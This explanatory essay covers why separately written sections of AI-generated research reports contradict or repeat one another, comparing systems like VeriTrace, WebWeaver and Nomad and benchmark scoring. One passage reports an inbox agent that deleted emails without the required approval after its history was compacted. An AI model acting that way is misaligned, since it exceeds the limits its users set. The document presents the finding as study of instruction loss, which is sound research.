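Sharing sources between sections makes the contexts longer. If each of 100 sources goes to two of the ten sections, the average section has 20 sources (20,000 tokens) instead of ten (10,000 tokens). That is still only a fifth of the collection, but it brings back some of the distractors that the restriction removed. Assigning the resettlement section only the extract with the date would add almost nothing to its context, but this requires identifying the need during planning.

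## How separately written sections lose coherence, and what repairs it

A document lacks coherence when its parts contradict or repeat one another, or don't connect. This can happen even when every section has the sources it needs.

### What goes wrong between sections

Repetition is the easiest fault to notice. In the report on the dam, the sections on fish and farming might both explain that the operator stores water in spring and releases it in autumn, because each writer expects the reader to need this. Writers who don't know about each other's work often choose the same material. The same can happen across whole reports. *Nomad* presents a sample of six titles that OpenAI's o3-deep-research produced from one collection of UN and World Health Organization documents. All six mention crises, and four use the word "polycrisis". Nomad's developers picked the sample to highlight their own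 system's variety, so it may exaggerate the problem.

Conflicting definitions do more damage. One section might count a family as displaced only if it lost its home, while another includes families that lost only farmland. The first then reports 12,000 displaced people and the second calculates compensation for 15,000. Both figures could be right, but they look contradictory to the reader.

Sections can also fail to connect with each other. In a report on a dam, one section might predict that silt will fill a third of the reservoir by 2050, while another forecasts constant electricity output until 2060 without mentioning silt. Or the conclusion might recommend demolishing the dam when no section has discussed what demolition would cost or achieve.

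Models make such mistakes in single-pass reports too. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) studied reports that models wrote from web search results in response to a single prompt. One report divided Chinese society into nine classes whose population shares added up to more than 100%. Another, advising someone on whether to leave a job for a funded doctorate, described the financial and psychological risks and then the career benefits, but never weighed them against each other. A third claimed that government policy was increasing demand for a type of laboratory device, without naming a policy that would lead anyone to buy one.

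A report can therefore be disjointed even when one writer wrote all of it. LangChain's disjointed reports suggest that writing sections in parallel makes the problem worse, but Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, so their examples don't show by how much.

### Showing the writer the earlier sections

The simplest repair is to write the sections in order and keep the finished ones in the context. The writer of the compensation section can then find the figure of 12,000 and the definition behind it. But if a source for the ninth section shows that a figure in the third is out of date, the third section stays unchanged unless something sends the system back to it. The writer of the ninth section can see the earlier claim but not its source, so it may notice a conflict that it cannot explain.

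Shi and colleagues combine this method with an instruction not to repeat the earlier sections, which their prompt can include. The writer may restate only the minimum the reader needs and may cite only the current section's evidence.

Other parts of the same prompt have the opposite effect, because they call for a "self-contained" section and require the writer to cover every point in that part of the outline. Shi and colleagues print a draft outline on the investor Duan Yongping that puts the same list of things not to do under both simplicity and risk management, so a writer that follows the prompt has to discuss it twice. Later revisions may have fixed this outline, but the example shows why it can be better to remove repetition before the writing starts.

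Shi and colleagues point out that an outline tends to scatter or duplicate knowledge that several sections need, which makes contradictions hard to detect. Their map of facts and relations stores each concept once. Adding the map raised readability on DeepResearch Bench from 47.35 to 49.30 with GPT-4.1 and from 48.75 to 49.81 with GPT-5. But the system uses the map to choose searches, and the writing prompt doesn't include it, so two sections can still describe the same concept differently. The gain probably came from better research and outlines. The experiment also didn't test the effect of the instruction to avoid repetition.

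### Sharing the line of argument

An outline like the one WebWeaver's writer keeps in its context lists the topics but may not explain how one leads to the next. For the dam, the argument might be that silt reduces storage, less storage means less electricity, and less electricity weakens the case for repairs. A writer who knows this argument has a reason to mention silt in the section on electricity and can base the conclusion on it.

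Nomad gives the report its argument by recording how the research developed. At each step, the research model writes down its current hypothesis, the new evidence and its reason for the next search. Once a finding passes a check, the report generator receives the whole record with its citations. According to *Nomad*, spelling out the reasoning makes the report more coherent. That is plausible, but the developers' component tests covered the research model, the checking model and hypothesis generation, not the record.

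Giving each section writer the full record also restores much of the material that restriction is meant to remove, including hypotheses the model later abandoned. A few sentences stating the argument would take up far less of each writer's context, but someone has to write them after the research and before the sections.

### Planning the sections in order

VeriTrace deals with repetition at the planning stage and keeps the restriction on sources strict. After the research is finished, an outline planner reads the graph of concepts and an index of the evidence for each concept. It then divides the report into sections and assigns concepts to them. The planner drops any possible section that has too little evidence, so no writer has to pad it.

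A second model then plans the sections one at a time. For each section, it receives the findings on the assigned concepts, a numbered index of the evidence, and the plans for all earlier sections. It lists the points to make and attaches two to five pieces of evidence to each, skipping any point that an earlier plan covers. At this stage it has only a description of what each piece of evidence addresses, not the quotation.

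The section's writer receives the planned points, the quotations attached to them and the most recent part of the report, by default up to 15,000 characters. Software strips the citation numbers from this earlier text so that the writer can't reuse them. Once the writer finishes, the software also deletes any citation that isn't in the section's plan.

*VeriTrace* describes a run that produced a report on how the world's wealthiest governments invest. The system collected 594 extracts from 103 sources, planned 52 points in eight sections and wrote about 25,000 characters. If the sections were equally long and the default limit applied, the last writer received the text of roughly five of the seven earlier sections. The last planner received all seven earlier plans. Plans are much shorter than finished sections, so the system can check the whole report for repetition without filling the context.

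Skipping repeated points leaves contradictions unresolved. VeriTrace tries to catch them during the research. When a new finding conflicts with an earlier one on the same criterion, a model records both claims, chooses one to keep and gives its reason. This would probably catch two different figures for the number of displaced people. It might miss the conflict if the figures were found for different questions, one about resettlement and the other about compensation. Choosing one figure can also hide a real disagreement between the sources.

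### What VeriTrace's scores show

Three systems that give their writers very different amounts of evidence scored within a point of each other for readability on DeepResearch Bench. VeriTrace scored 49.87 and WebWeaver scored 49.23, both using Qwen3.5-27B. These scores are means of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.50 and 0.41. The difference of 0.64 is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. FS-Researcher, whose writer can use all the collected evidence for every section, scored 49.37 in a single run.

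Human readers saw a clearer difference. Four annotators with PhD-level training compared VeriTrace's and WebWeaver's reports on 20 tasks without knowing which system wrote which. They found VeriTrace's report more readable in 46 of 80 judgments and WebWeaver's in two, with 32 ties. The benchmark's readability score may therefore miss differences that people notice. But the annotators also found VeriTrace's report more insightful in 55 judgments, and a report with better analysis may seem easier to read.

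Neither comparison shows that planning the sections in order caused the difference. *VeriTrace* reports that its tests removed parts of the system's research process but always left the writing stage intact. With four research mechanisms removed, readability fell by an average of 1.51 points, to about 48.4. This was below WebWeaver's score, even though the planners still worked in order and skipped repeated points. The quality of the research evidently affects how well a report reads.

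Even with the strict filter, VeriTrace's citation accuracy was only 68.46% with Qwen3.5-27B and 73.28% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so roughly three in ten cited statements failed the check. The filter ensures that each citation belongs to the section's plan, but the writer can still overstate what the quotation supports.

Some of those failures may arise because VeriTrace attaches several pieces of evidence to each point, while DeepResearch Bench checks one page at a time. Shi and colleagues had a similar problem. With GPT-5, adding their map raised the average number of supported citations from 66.06 to 79.65 but lowered citation accuracy from 61.15% to 57.55%. They attribute the drop mainly to claims that combine sources, and report that judging the sources together confirmed this.

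### What a running summary drops

Another way to keep the context short is to give each writer a summary of the earlier sections, as Singh's system does. But the summary may leave out details that later sections need in order to agree with earlier ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured a similar loss. They placed standing instructions, such as "don't act until I tell you to", in chats and agent sessions of about 100,000 tokens, then shortened the history using several methods. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. In a separate experiment, an agent reviewing an inbox was told not to delete anything without approval. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before the history was shortened, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the instruction was missing from the summary.

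A definition in a report is like a standing instruction, because it applies to everything that follows but isn't one of the main findings. A summary of the resettlement section might keep the figure of 12,000 displaced people but drop the definition, so the next writer wouldn't know that the figure excludes families who lost only farmland. Wang and colleagues tested instructions rather than definitions or figures, so their 17% doesn't estimate how much a report's summary would lose.

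Summaries of shorter histories preserved more of the instructions. In one setting, about 90% survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, although the summaries were about as long as those of longer histories. Updating a summary after every section might therefore work better than summarizing a long report all at once, but each update is another chance to lose information.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by keeping the instructions separate from the summary. A small model read each user message, copied any standing instructions into a list and attached the list to the shortened history. This preserved over 90% of the instructions. A report writer could keep a similar list of agreed definitions, units and important figures, each with its source. This list would be harder to compile because definitions are scattered through the prose, while the experiment's instructions were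 all in user messages.

The writer also might not follow the list. In the inbox experiment, 13 sessions still had unauthorized deletions when the instruction was repeated after the history was shortened, down from 30 without the repetition.

### What an editor can repair without the sources

A final editing pass gives one model the whole finished document. Even without the sources, the model can cut a second explanation of a dam's operating schedule or move a definition to where the reader first needs it. But if the number of people displaced is 12,000 in one section and 15,000 in another, the model can't tell from the text alone which is correct. It may delete the correct figure, or make the report consistent by inventing an increase from 12,000 to 15,000.

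Smaller changes carry the same risk. Replacing two terms with one can change what a figure refers to. Joining a sentence about silt to one about falling electricity output with "as a result" adds a causal claim that may have no support in either source. Even with other models' notes to work from, MS-Agent's editor made mistakes in about 17% of the sentences that Hirsch and colleagues checked.

One precaution is to give the editor the evidence as well. *HLTCOE at TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Yang, Lawrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined two models' reports on the same topic. It also received the retrieved documents so that it could check and correct both reports. The published results don't show how much the documents helped. To keep the context short for a long report, a builder could instead have the editor mark each conflict and then give it only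 the sources for the conflicting passages.

### Whether the scores measure coherence

An evaluation can reward incoherent reports. For the same TREC task, Yang and colleagues built another system that didn't attempt connected prose, because the scoring rewarded individual sentences rather than coherence and readability. The system extracted facts from the search results, grouped them into twenty facts and used each as a sentence, citing the documents it came from. The table gives the ARGUE scores, with a column for each language of the source documents.

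| Type of report and model | Chinese | Persian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, GPT-4o | 0.726 | 0.872 | 0.808 |
| Separate facts, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.587 | 0.646 | 0.602 |
| Connected prose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.528 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| Connected prose, GPT-4o | 0.496 | 0.449 | 0.415 |

Even the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher with separate facts than the stronger models did with connected prose, mainly because more of the sentences in the separate facts had support. Citation precision was 0.90 to 0.95 for the connected reports and 0.80 to 0.92 for the separate facts, so worse citations don't explain the connected reports' lower scores. A builder who relied on this score would have no reason to repair the transitions between sections.

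*ReportLogic* tries to measure what such scores leave out. It compares pairs of reports on the same question using eight criteria. Five concern coherence: whether the report takes a clear position, whether each section contributes to it, whether definitions and figures agree, whether the report introduces concepts before using them, and whether each passage leads to the next. The other three concern the evidence, the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, and the limits on each claim. For each pair, a model turns the criteria into specific questions and points to the passages to examine. Three trained annotators then choose the better report by majority vote.

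People found contradictions the hardest fault to judge. Agreement between the annotators, corrected for chance and with 1 as perfect agreement, was between 0.68 and 0.78 on seven of the criteria, but only 0.42 on whether definitions and figures were consistent. One likely reason is that a reader has to remember a figure from several pages earlier to notice that it conflicts with another. A few human readers therefore can't be relied on to catch the fault that separate writing is most likely to cause.

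Zhao and colleagues found other weaknesses in judging models by altering the reports they judged. Making a report longer without improving its logic was the most consistently effective way to win a judge's preference. This may have helped WebWeaver's restricted writer, which scored higher for readability but also wrote longer reports. When the researchers damaged the links between adjacent passages or between evidence and conclusions, OpenAI's o3 was particularly likely to prefer the damaged version. They suggest that models built for reasoning fill in the missing steps themselves. If so, such a judge could approve a report whose sections don't connect.

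Checks for specific faults may be more useful to a builder than one overall score. *Nomad*, for example, includes a measure of redundancy between a report's sections. Software could also list every figure and definition with its section, and a model could compare entries about the same thing. The two counts of displaced people would then appear together in a short list, where a judge is much less likely to overlook the conflict.
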